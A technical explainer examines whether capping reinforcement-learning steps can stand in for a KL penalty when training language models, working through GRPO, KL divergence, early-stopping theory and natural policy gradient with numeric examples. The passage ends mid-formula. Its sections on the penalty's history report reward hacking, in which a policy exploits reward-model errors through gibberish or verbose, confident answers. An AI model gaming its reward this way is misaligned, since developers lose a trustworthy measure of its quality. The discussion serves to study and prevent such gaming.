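# Limited training steps as a substitute for a KL penalty in reinforcement learning of language models

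## What the KL penalty does and why some training recipes leave it out

A KL penalty is a term in the reinforcement learning objective that lowers a language model's score in proportion to how far its output probabilities have moved from those of an earlier model. Most training on human preferences uses one, but in 2025 several groups left it out when training models to reason through mathematics problems. One defence is that these runs have too few updates, each too small, to move the model far from where it began, so a penalty would have little effect.

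### From pretraining to a policy-gradient update

Pretraining produces a base model by training a neural network to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Given a prompt, the base model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Developers often then use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning comes after that, or directly after pretraining. A reinforcement learning run begins from a model called its starting checkpoint. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

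Each response receives a numerical reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), this comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which of several responses people would prefer. In mathematics, a short program can compare the final answer with the known one and return 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. This is called a verifiable reward.

A policy-gradient update then shifts probability toward the responses that scored better. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common version of the method, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and weights each by its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the log-probability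 of the correct responses and lowers that of the wrong ones, by an amount that depends on the learning rate. The cycle then repeats with new samples from the updated policy. No step compares the policy with the starting checkpoint, and a kind of response that keeps scoring above average keeps gaining probability.

### KL divergence and the penalized objective

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. With π for the policy and π₀ for the starting checkpoint, its value for a given prompt is

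KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses y and the unit is the nat. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the starting checkpoint gives each a probability of 0.5. Training raises A to 0.9. The divergence is then 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. At A = 0.99 it is 0.637, and certainty of A gives ln 2 = 0.693, the most this example allows. The starting point matters a great deal, though. Had the starting checkpoint given A a probability of only 0.01, the same policy with A at 0.9 would stand at 3.82 nats. The divergence is large when the policy favours responses that were very improbable before.

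The exact KL divergence is a sum over all possible responses, which are too many to compute in practice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the usual estimate, which samples responses from the policy and averages the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities for each response. This log ratio is the sum of the log ratios of the response's tokens, so a training program can also apply the penalty token by token.

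The penalized objective is

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

that is, expected reward minus β times KL, averaged over the prompts x in the training set. Here π_ref is the reference model, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, often the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning. In the example with two responses, let A earn 1 and B earn 0, and let the reference model give each 0.5. Moving A from 0.9 to 0.99 gains 0.09 in reward and adds 0.269 nats. With β = 0.1 the extra divergence costs 0.027 and the move pays. With β = 1 it costs 0.269 and the move does not pay, so the policy settles short of certainty however long training lasts (the exact solution multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales).

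β sets a price per nat and leaves the final divergence open. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the penalty to large pretrained models, found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near a target, such as 10 nats for a task that asked for cheerful prose.

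### The failures behind the penalty

The same work shows what can happen without the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to continue excerpts from novels in a positive tone, using a classifier of product reviews as the reward. Without the penalty, the samples they printed for three different excerpts all began "!! These These These sound flowed instantly easily", and the classifier rated this output 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for varied output changed the gibberish but did not remove it. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the KL term rewards variety, keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and was the only part of the training objective on these tasks that favored coherent, on-topic text.

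The middle job matters most in the later debate. A reward model is trained on samples from an earlier model, and its scores are reliable only for text that resembles those samples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that without the penalty, the model being trained collapses onto a narrow set of responses that exploit the reward model's errors. This is called overoptimization, in which the training reward keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has peaked. Gibberish is the crudest form, but Lambert also lists verbose and confident answers that score well without being more helpful. No one would notice this problem from the reward curve.

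A third worry is that the model will lose other abilities, which the penalty has been less successful at preventing. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, lost some performance on public language benchmarks, and Lambert recounts that its developers mixed pretraining text back into the objective to repair this. One likely reason the penalty gives only partial protection is that the objective averages the divergence over the prompts in the reinforcement-learning data, so changes that appear only on other prompts are not penalized.

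### Reasons for dropping it

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that verifiable rewards remove the main reason for a KL penalty. A rule that compares answers is as accurate for strange text as for ordinary text, so the reward stays valid however far the policy moves from the reference model. They set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero throughout, which also saves the memory and computation that a reference model needs. The argument is sound for the correctness of the final answer, but it doesn't cover the text before the answer, which such a rule doesn't check, or abilities that the training prompts don't exercise. Developers who see problems in these areas often add a specific remedy. For example, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists a reward for keeping to one language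 alongside the reward for correct outcomes.

*DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes the penalty for a different reason. RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour while keeping it close to the initial model, but *DAPO* argues that this restriction is unnecessary in training for long chains of reasoning, because the policy can diverge a great deal from the initial model. The fact that a policy moves far does not show that this is harmless. The argument makes more sense if large movement is the purpose of the run, in which the score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from near 0 to 50%. The breakdown of results credits five other changes with successive gains but does not include removing the penalty, so it does not test that change directly. A milder proposal, *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025), keeps the term but weights it by how certain the pretrained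 model is at each token. This leaves more room for exploration where the pretrained model was unsure, and it beat the standard penalty on addition problems.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a KL term in the loss, with a KL term in the reward, and with neither. The run without a KL term had the best average score on three benchmarks, and its responses grew longest. The KL terms also slowed training, used computation, and added settings to tune. Their 32-billion-parameter model, trained without any KL term, scored 84.9 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 83.3 for its base model. This is reassuring about lost abilities on exam questions, but it is little evidence about conversation or refusals. Liu and colleagues cite this work when they remark that dropping the term may improve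 performance, so the two papers are not independent evidence on that point.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* still includes the KL penalty in its training objective, with a corrected estimator, and reports that different domains benefit from different strengths. For mathematics, a relatively weak penalty, or none, can give better results. This is a practical observation from a setup that trains mathematics, agent tasks and general conversation in the same stage and still relies on a reward model for the general tasks. It supports leaving the penalty out in some domains, but not in all of them.

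*Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's study of prolonged training, keeps the penalty for reasoning too. It argues that the case for dropping the penalty often concerns base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, and that a run starting from an already capable fine-tuned model still gains stability and variety from it. The distinction is plausible, but an experiment in an appendix by Hu and colleagues counts against it. They trained a Llama model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, and training was most stable and final performance was best without the KL loss.

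None of these reasons for leaving out the penalty involves a short run. Lambert instead says that developers removed it as reinforcement-learning runs grew longer than those of RLHF and rewards became harder to exploit, because they wanted the policy to explore further. The DeepSeek-V3.2 run lasted thousands of steps. The success of these recipes therefore doesn't support the separate argument that limited training can replace the penalty.

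### The substitution claim

When β is zero, there is no KL penalty, but the distance between the final and initial parameters is still at most the sum of the lengths of the updates. A few small updates therefore keep the parameters close to where they began, and they keep the policy close too, as long as small changes in the parameters make small changes in the probabilities. This is the argument for substituting a limit on training steps for the penalty. The limit applies to the step budget, which is the learning rate times the number of updates. It is a form of implicit regularization because it comes from how training runs rather than from a term in the objective. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) connects modern fine-tuning with this older idea from statistics.

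In the example with two responses, suppose the only adjustable parameter is the log-odds of A, which starts at zero, and the learning rate is 0.1. Ten exact gradient steps on the expected reward raise the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.56, a divergence of 0.008 nats. A thousand steps raise it to 0.99, a divergence of 0.63 nats. Training without a penalty would eventually converge to always choosing A, and a step limit stops the run before then, whereas a penalty would change where training converges.

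The claim is only about how far the policy moves from its starting point. A short run and a penalized run may still produce different policies, and a policy close to its starting point can still have faults. A short run may also end before the model learns the task.

### Three kinds of early stopping

"Early stopping" covers several practices that limit different quantities. The simplest is a fixed step count. Hu and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model for 1,100 steps, then for 100 more on problems that had been hard for it. A fixed count caps the number of updates and, together with the learning rate, sets the step budget before the run begins, but how far the policy moves within that budget depends on the gradients. Step count also matters in runs with a KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues found that after 2 million sampled continuations their policies were still well short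 of the best reward available at the same divergence, and that more training closed most of the gap.

Developers can instead track a validation score, measured on prompts or by a judge not used in training, and keep the checkpoint with the highest score. This guards against overoptimization to the extent that the score measures quality well. It does not limit the divergence, because a policy whose score keeps improving may keep changing indefinitely.

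Under a KL threshold, training ends when the measured divergence from the starting checkpoint passes a chosen value, say 10 nats. Of the three stopping rules, this one limits the model's movement most directly, though only on the prompts used for the measurement. It differs from the adjustable β of Ziegler and colleagues, which holds the divergence near a target while training continues. The claim that limited training steps can substitute for a KL penalty concerns a fixed step count. A developer who stops at a KL threshold doesn't need that claim, because they measure the divergence directly and don't have to predict it from the number of steps.

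All three rules begin from the starting checkpoint, so they can only keep the model close to that checkpoint. In Open-Reasoner-Zero, the starting checkpoint is the base model. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) uses the name "zero RL" for this arrangement, and its objective includes a KL penalty. In DeepSeek-V3.2, the final stage of reinforcement learning starts from a model trained on the output of specialist models, each of which had already been through large-scale reinforcement learning. Even if that last stage changes the model only slightly, the result may be very different from the pretrained model.

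The KL divergences of successive training stages do not generally add up to the total divergence. Suppose a base model gives response A a probability of 0.01, supervised fine-tuning raises it to 0.5, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.9. The divergences of the two stages are 1.61 and 0.37 nats, which sum to 1.98, but the final policy's divergence from the base model is 3.82 nats. With an explicit penalty, a developer can choose the base model, or any other with the same vocabulary, as the reference, whereas a step limit's reference is always the model the run started from.

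## Converting a stopping time into a penalty strength in the simplest case

A step limit keeps a model near its starting checkpoint, and for a quadratic loss, simple algebra shows how strong a penalty it replaces. That penalty is on the squared distance between two sets of parameters, so it is related to the KL penalty but not the same. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2019) traces the link between early stopping and this kind of penalty to applied mathematics in the 1970s and to neural networks in 1989.

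### One direction at a time

The simplest case is a model with a single parameter w, which starts at w₀. Its loss is (h/2)(w − w*)², which is lowest at w*. The larger the curvature h, the more steeply the loss rises as w moves away from w*.

Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η removes a fraction ηh of the remaining distance to w*. After T steps a fraction (1 − ηh)^T remains. If the steps are small, this is close to exp(−ht), where t = ηT is the step budget (the limit of infinitely small steps is known as gradient flow). The fraction of the distance covered is then

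1 − exp(−ht).

With h = 1, a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the exact fraction is 0.634 and the formula gives 0.632.

Now suppose that training runs until it converges, but the loss includes a penalty (λ/2)(w − w₀)². At the new minimum the two slopes cancel, so h(w − w*) + λ(w − w₀) = 0. Solving for w puts it at a fraction

h / (h + λ)

of the way from w₀ to w*. When h is small, the stopped run covers about ht and the penalized solution about h/λ. These agree if λ = 1/t, so the effective penalty strength is one divided by the step budget, or 1/(ηT). For larger h the agreement is rougher:

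| ht | Fraction covered by stopping at t | Fraction covered with λ = 1/t | Penalty that matches stopping exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.95/t |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.58/t |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.0005/t |

Setting the two fractions equal gives the penalty in the last column, h/(exp(ht) − 1). A quadratic loss with many parameters splits into independent directions, each with its own curvature, and the same calculation applies to each. A stopped run therefore exactly solves a penalized problem with a different penalty in each direction, as Ali and colleagues prove. That penalty is never more than 1/t, and it is almost zero in steep directions.

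Gradient descent thus learns steep directions before flat ones. Suppose one direction has curvature 10 and another 0.01. At t = 1 the run has covered more than 99.99% of the distance in the steep direction and 1% in the flat one. The flat direction reaches 9.5% at t = 10 and 63% at t = 100. In effect, 1/t is a cutoff. Training is nearly complete in directions with curvature well above it and has barely begun in directions with curvature well below it, so a short run does not shrink all the changes of a long run by the same proportion.

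*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) checks this numerically on a linear regression. It estimates a separate penalty for each direction from a run stopped at step 500, and the solution under those penalties matches the weights where the run stopped.

### How closely the two solutions agree

The best-known theorem on this link compares early stopping with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients. Gradient descent starts with all coefficients at zero, so stopping early keeps them near zero, as the ridge penalty does. Ali and colleagues prove that the risk of gradient flow at any time t is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with penalty strength λ = 1/t, with no assumptions about the input data. Risk here is the expected squared distance between the estimated coefficients and the true ones.

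The proof splits risk into bias, the error from not moving far enough toward the truth, and variance, the error from fitting noise in the data. At λ = 1/t, the stopped run covers at least as much of the distance as ridge regression in every direction, so its bias is never larger. It covers at most 1.2985 times as much, and the ratio peaks near ht = 1.8. Variance grows with the square of that ratio, so the stopped run's variance is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times that of ridge regression.

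For the substitution claim, 1.2985 is the more useful number because a penalty on a language model is meant to limit movement, whereas risk measures closeness to an unknown truth. The ratio lies between 1 and 1.30 in every direction, so the stopped solution always ends between 1 and 1.30 times as far from the start as the penalized one. On a quadratic loss, a step limit therefore restrains movement slightly less than a penalty of 1/(ηT) does.

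The two methods match more closely when each has its best setting. If the true coefficients favour no direction on average, the risk of the best stopped run is between 1 and 1.22 times that of the best ridge solution. In a simulation with 500 data points and 1,000 coefficients, the ratio was 1.004 at the best settings and at worst 1.22 at λ = 1/t. When Ali and colleagues instead paired the solutions by the size of their coefficients, the worst ratio fell to 1.005. They have no theory for this result, but it suggests that the distance a run has moved is a much better guide to the matching penalty than the number of steps.

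Even the best stopping time may not close a small gap between early stopping and an explicit penalty. Stark and Steinerberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, find that in high-dimensional regression no stopping time is nearly statistically efficient, even when the best explicit penalty is.

### Learning-rate schedules and momentum

Real training takes discrete steps, often with a changing learning rate. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) shows that the equivalence holds for almost any learning rate schedule. A step with learning rate ηᵢ multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηᵢh, so the product of these factors replaces exp(−ht). If the steps are small, the product depends only on the sum of the learning rates, so the effective penalty strength is one divided by that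 sum.

This makes a step count misleading when the learning rate decays. One of their test schedules multiplies the rate by 0.9825 after every step. The rates then add up to at most 57 times the first one, however long the run lasts, so the effective penalty never falls below its level after 57 steps at the full rate. On regression problems built from images of handwritten digits, this was the only one of the six schedules they tried where stopping early brought no benefit, because the decay had already limited the training.

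A single step that overshoots the optimum matches a negative penalty. For example, a step with ηh = 1.5 covers 150% of the distance to the optimum, and the matching penalty strength is −h/3, which rewards distance from the start. Taking only a few steps is therefore no substitute for a penalty when the steps are very large.

Momentum also changes the conversion. A momentum optimizer adds a fixed share of the previous update to each new one, so steps in a consistent direction grow larger. For least squares, Wang, Zhou and Fu (2022), in *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*, match a run stopped at time t with a penalty of λ = 2/t². They define t as T√η, where T is the number of steps and η is the learning rate, so the penalty is 2/(ηT²), and taking ten times as many steps divides it by 100. They bound the stopped run's risk at 1.54 times that of ridge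 regression, and between 1 and 1.035 times when both have their best settings.

This result depends on the amount of damping, which sets how quickly past updates fade. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues set the damping separately for each direction, just high enough to keep the parameter from oscillating around its optimum. The bound fails for much heavier damping. With a curvature of 1, damping of 10 and t = 10, 37% of the initial distance to the optimum remains under their formula for the solution, but the inequality behind the factor of 1.54 allows only 2.4%.

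The heavy case is more relevant for small learning rates. If each update carries over 0.9 of the previous one, every gradient eventually moves the parameters 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times as far as it would without the carry-over. After the first few dozen steps, the run therefore behaves like plain gradient descent with a learning rate ten times as large, in all but the steepest directions. Its effective penalty strength is 0.1/(ηT), which is again inversely proportional to the number of steps.

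### Using a penalty and a step limit together

A run can use both early stopping and an explicit penalty, and Sonthalia and colleagues work out when stopping adds nothing to the penalty. Let τ² be the variance of the noise in each training answer, n the number of training examples, and σ² the variance of the difference between each coefficient's starting value and its true value. Stopping early can lower the average risk if and only if the penalty is below τ²/(nσ²), which is also the best penalty for a run that trains to convergence. Stark and Steinerberger proved this independently for constant learning rates.

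In one simulation with 40 examples, the threshold penalty λ* was 0.306. Stopping early helped at penalties of 0 and 0.061 but not at 0.306 or 0.49. Sonthalia and colleagues estimate that, without any penalty, the best step budget for a direction with curvature h is ln(1 + h/λ*)/h. In flat directions this comes to 1/λ*, the usual conversion. Where h is ten times λ*, the best budget is about a quarter as long, so no single stopping time is best for every direction.

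The threshold concerns accuracy and depends on noise in the data. The same equations give a more direct comparison for movement. In a very flat direction, a run of length t with penalty λ moves (1 − exp(−λt))/(λt) times as far as the same run without a penalty. A penalty of 0.1/t shortens the movement by 5%, a penalty of 1/t by 37%, and a penalty of 10/t by 90%. The reduction is proportionally smaller in steeper directions. In the quadratic case, the substitution claim is therefore that dropping a penalty makes little difference if its strength was far below 1/t = 1/(ηT), and a large difference if it was far above.

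### Beyond least squares

Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, extend the link to any fixed loss that is smooth and convex. Smooth means that the slope changes at a limited rate, and convex means that the loss curves upward everywhere or is flat, so it has no separate valleys. With f for the loss, θ₀ for the starting parameters, θ_T for the parameters after T steps, and z for any other set of parameters, their inequality is

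f(θ_T) − f(z) ≤ ( ‖θ₀ − z‖² − ‖θ_T − z‖² ) / (2ηT).

The proof bounds the loss after each step by how much that step reduces the squared distance to z. Adding these bounds over all the steps cancels the intermediate distances. The learning rate must be at most 1/L, where L is the largest curvature of the loss.

The effective strength is again 1/(ηT), but the match is looser than for a quadratic. In the units used above, the stopped run's loss plus a penalty of strength 1/(2ηT) is no greater than the minimum of the loss plus a penalty four times as strong, 2/(ηT). This result bounds the penalized loss but does not guarantee that the stopped and penalized solutions are close. In experiments on linear, logistic and Poisson regression, Paik and colleagues found much closer agreement than the bound guarantees. They also prove a version for probabilities, in which KL divergence replaces squared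 distance.

Setting z equal to θ₀ in the inequality gives a limit on movement:

‖θ_T − θ₀‖² ≤ 2ηT · ( f(θ₀) − f(θ_T) ).

The squared distance the parameters move from their starting point is at most 2ηT times the improvement in the loss, where η is the learning rate and T is the number of steps. This limit holds with exact gradients and a small enough learning rate, even if the loss is not convex. If the loss is minus the expected value of a 0-or-1 reward, it can improve by at most 1, so the parameters can move at most √(2ηT).

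Logistic regression, like the example with two responses, can have its optimum at infinity. With more parameters than examples, a model can often separate the training data perfectly, and gradient descent then increases the parameters forever as the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows that a suitably stopped run gives well-calibrated probabilities, while the excess risk grows without limit if training continues forever. It also bounds the difference between the stopped and penalized solutions, both in length and in angle. Early stopping is most valuable in cases like this, where nothing else keeps the predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1.

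### The effect of a longer run

For plain gradient descent, the effective penalty strength in weight space is 1/(ηT), where η is the learning rate and T is the number of steps. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, it is 10,000 after 100 steps, 1,000 after 1,000 steps and 100 after 10,000 steps. These absolute values mean little because they depend on the scale of the loss and of the parameters, and they are not comparable with the coefficient β of a KL penalty. The ratios are more informative: multiplying either the number of steps or the learning rate by ten divides the penalty strength by ten, and doubling the steps while halving the learning rate leaves it unchanged.

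An explicit KL penalty keeps the same strength however long training lasts. Without one, the limit on training steps is the only restraint, and a developer who extends the run weakens it, even though the training program has no explicit regularization setting to change.

Cutting the penalty to a tenth can increase movement by much less than a factor of ten. In a direction where ht rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the fraction covered rises almost tenfold, from 0.010 to 0.095. Where ht rises from 1 to 10, the fraction rises only from 0.63 to 1.00. The extra steps mostly change the directions in which a shorter run would have moved very little.

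### What does not carry over to language models

The reinforcement learning objective is neither quadratic nor convex. In the example with two responses, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds of A is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of A. Suppose the starting checkpoint gives A a probability of 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.1. Exact gradient ascent takes about 1,080 steps to reach 0.5. After half of those steps, p is only 0.021. The log-odds move by 0.75 in the first half and by 3.84 in the second. On a quadratic loss, with steps small enough not to overshoot, the parameters never move farther in the second half than in the first. So a developer who sees little change after 500 steps cannot assume that the next 500 will also change little.

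The choice of optimizer matters at least as much. Language-model training usually uses Adam, which divides the average gradient of each parameter by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If one parameter has a steady gradient of 1 and another a steady gradient of 0.001, plain gradient descent moves the first a thousand times as far. Adam moves both by about the learning rate each step, so parameters with small gradients no longer stay near their starting values. Sonthalia and colleagues leave Adam to future work because their results assume learning rates that do not depend on the path of training.

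The limit of √(2ηT) also fails under Adam. For a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and 1,000 steps, the limit is a distance of 0.045. Adam could move each parameter by about 0.001 over those steps, which in a model with 7 billion parameters would add up to a distance of 84 if every parameter moved steadily in one direction. The actual distance is smaller because real gradients change sign. The step budget still caps how far each parameter can move, but it no longer acts like a squared-distance penalty of strength 1/(ηT).

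The theorems also assume that every step uses the exact gradient of one fixed loss. In on-policy training, the responses come from the current policy, so the training data change as the policy changes. The expected reward over a fixed set of prompts is still a fixed function of the parameters, but training only estimates it from samples. In GRPO, a group of responses that are all wrong has no effect on the update, because each reward equals the group's mean. A hard prompt may therefore have no effect for hundreds of steps, until the policy first solves it. Sampling noise also moves the parameters even where the average gradient is zero. Some developers, including Hu and colleagues, also change the prompts during the run.

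Finally, equal distances in weights can produce different changes in behaviour. In the example with two responses, raising the log-odds of A by 1 from a probability of 0.5 produces a divergence of 0.11 nats. The same change from a probability of 0.99 produces 0.003 nats. A KL penalty would be about forty times as large for the first change as for the second, while a penalty on squared distance in weights would be the same for both.

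## Applying the conversion to a model's output probabilities

The conversion between a step budget and a penalty strength also holds for a model's output probabilities. It is exact under one idealized training method, where a run of T steps with learning rate η ends at the policy that is optimal under a KL penalty of strength β = 1/(ηT). Ordinary policy gradient deviates from this result, mostly late in a run.

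### The policy that a KL penalty selects

Consider one prompt with a finite set of possible responses. The starting checkpoint gives response y the probability π₀(y), and y earns the reward r(y). If the starting checkpoint is also the reference model, the penalized objective has a single best policy:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To check that no other policy does better, solve this formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective. The terms in π₀ cancel, which leaves

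J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective. *DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula by sampling responses from the reference model once, weighting each by exp(r/β)/Z, and training on them with ordinary supervised learning. On mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks, this did about as well as reinforcement learning with fresh samples, or better.

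Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result. The starting checkpoint is the prior, and r/β is the log-likelihood. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the resulting distribution, because Z absorbs the constant, so one can always shift the rewards to make the likelihoods valid probabilities.

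With a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, the shifted likelihoods are 1 and exp(−1/β). These can be treated as the probabilities that a correct response and a wrong response, respectively, pass a test. The penalized policy is then the distribution of the starting checkpoint's responses that pass. With β = 0.5, 13.5% of wrong responses pass, and a starting success rate of 10% becomes 45%. With β = 0.1, only 0.0045% of wrong responses pass, and the same starting rate becomes 99.96%.

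Korbak and colleagues use this reading to argue that penalized training can preserve fluency and variety because it reweights an existing distribution. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, which they note would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They also separate choosing a target distribution from reaching it. A run without a penalty has no such target, so anything it preserves must come from the path training takes.

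### Reaching the same policy by stopping early

An ordinary gradient step moves the parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest per unit of distance in parameter space. Natural policy gradient, which Sham Kakade introduced in 2001, instead measures distance by how much the policy's probabilities change. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) derives the natural policy gradient update for a softmax table, a policy with one adjustable number (a logit) for each response. Each response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit.

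In that case one step adds η times the response's advantage to its logit. The advantage is the response's reward minus the policy's current average reward. The average is the same for all responses and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, so

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp( η r(y) ) / Z_t.

Over T steps the exponential factors multiply, and the result is

π_T(y) = π₀(y) · exp( ηT · r(y) ) / Z.

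This is the penalized optimum with β = 1/(ηT). The match is exact for every response and every number of steps, unlike the match for a quadratic loss. It also holds for large steps, so one step with η = 2 gives the same policy as a hundred steps with η = 0.02. In the Bayesian reading, each step adds equally strong evidence, and stopping early limits the total amount.

*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) shows that natural policy gradient also includes a KL penalty. Each step finds the policy that maximizes η times the expected reward, minus the KL divergence from the current policy. This is a KL penalty of strength 1/η whose reference model is updated to the current policy at each step. T such steps allow as much change as a single penalty of strength 1/(ηT) measured from the initial policy.

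*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to reference resets, in which a developer periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. In theory, k rounds with a KL penalty of strength β are equivalent to one round at strength β/k. In the paper's experiments, the reward model's scores matched this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with the weaker penalty. The theory compares fully optimized policies and doesn't cover the training that produces them, so two runs with the same nominal penalty strength can still differ in quality.

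### What the identity assumes

No language model meets the assumptions behind this result. It assumes that the policy is a table, so raising one response's logit has no effect on other prompts and affects similar responses only through the rescaling. It also assumes a fixed reward function and exact gradients, which require knowing the reward of every response, including those that the policy would almost never produce. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that the exact update never reduces a response's probability to zero in a finite number of steps. A very rare correct response in the table therefore gains by the same factor as a common one, whereas a run that learns from samples cannot reinforce it until it appears.

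Treating a whole response as a single choice is a less serious simplification. A language model chooses one token at a time, and *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves the identity for tasks with many successive choices. That version uses infinitely small steps, and its divergence is the sum of the KL at each choice, weighted by how often the policy reaches it. For text with a reward only at the end, the identity carries over because each token's advantage is the change in expected reward from choosing that token. Over a complete response these changes add up to the final reward minus the average reward at the start, so the log-probability of the whole response changes at the same rate as in the table of responses. Steps of finite size introduce a small error because the probabilities are rescaled separately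 at each token.

*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) gives a single-step version of the conversion, in which the penalized optimum is equivalent to one natural gradient step with learning rate 1/β when the penalty is strong. The paper also compares this with PPO, which limits how far each update moves from the current policy and is the algorithm GRPO builds on. The resemblance is a reason to expect roughly similar behaviour from practical methods, but not an exact equivalence.

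### A prompt with a 10% success rate

Suppose the starting checkpoint solves a problem 10% of the time, and the reward is verifiable. Natural policy gradient multiplies the odds of success by exp(ηT). The starting odds are 1 to 9, so they become even when exp(ηT) = 9, that is, when ηT = 2.2. All correct responses gain by the same factor, and so do all wrong ones, so the KL divergence depends only on the success rate p and its starting value p₀:

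KL = p · ln( p/p₀ ) + (1 − p) · ln( (1 − p)/(1 − p₀) ).

At a success rate of 50% this is 0.5 · ln 5 + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51 nats.

| Step budget ηT | Equivalent β | Success rate | KL from the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 2.2 | 0.46 | 50% | 0.51 |
| 4.4 | 0.23 | 90% | 1.76 |
| 6.8 | 0.15 | 99% | 2.22 |
| no limit | 0 | 100% | 2.30 |

The last value is ln 10. In general, the divergence under a 0/1 reward never exceeds ln(1/p₀), however long training lasts. Müller and Cayci prove that this is the smallest divergence possible for a policy that is always correct. The limit is 0.69 nats for a prompt the model already solves half the time, 4.6 for one it solves 1% of the time, and 6.9 for 0.1%. For a whole training set, the limit is the average of ln(1/p₀) over the prompts, so hard problems contribute most of it.

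The policy at this limit is the starting distribution conditioned on success. A developer could sample from it without any training by drawing responses from the starting checkpoint and discarding the wrong ones, which in this example would take about ten draws per accepted response. No response can therefore become more than 1/p₀ times as likely as it was. If 1 in 1,000 of the starting checkpoint's responses to this problem switch languages halfway, at most 1 in 100 can do so after training, and only if all of those responses were correct. An idealized run with a verifiable reward therefore needs neither a KL penalty nor a step limit to prevent extreme divergence on its training prompts.

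The table also shows that a typical small penalty would do little here. At β = 0.1, the penalized policy succeeds 99.96% of the time and has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats, almost the same as with no penalty. Holding the success rate to 50% would require a β of about 0.46, which few developers would want for a problem with a reliable answer key.

The learning rate in this calculation is not comparable to a setting such as 10⁻⁶ for Adam, so one cannot read ηT from a configuration file. For a single prompt, one can instead infer it from the result. A rise from 10% to 50% corresponds to an ηT of 2.2 with any optimizer, if the run stayed close to this idealized path. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the rate of progress. With the exact standard deviation, the same natural gradient path reaches 50% at a nominal ηT of 0.93 and 90% at 1.85, instead of 2.2 and 4.4.

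A run may use both a penalty and a step limit. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with noisy verifiable rewards, works out the effect of a KL penalty under natural gradient in continuous time. The penalty pulls the log-odds of success back toward the reference model's value at a rate of β times the gap. An accurate 0/1 reward pushes them up at a rate of 1. Together, over a step budget t = ηT, they raise the log-odds by

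(1 − exp(−βt)) / β,

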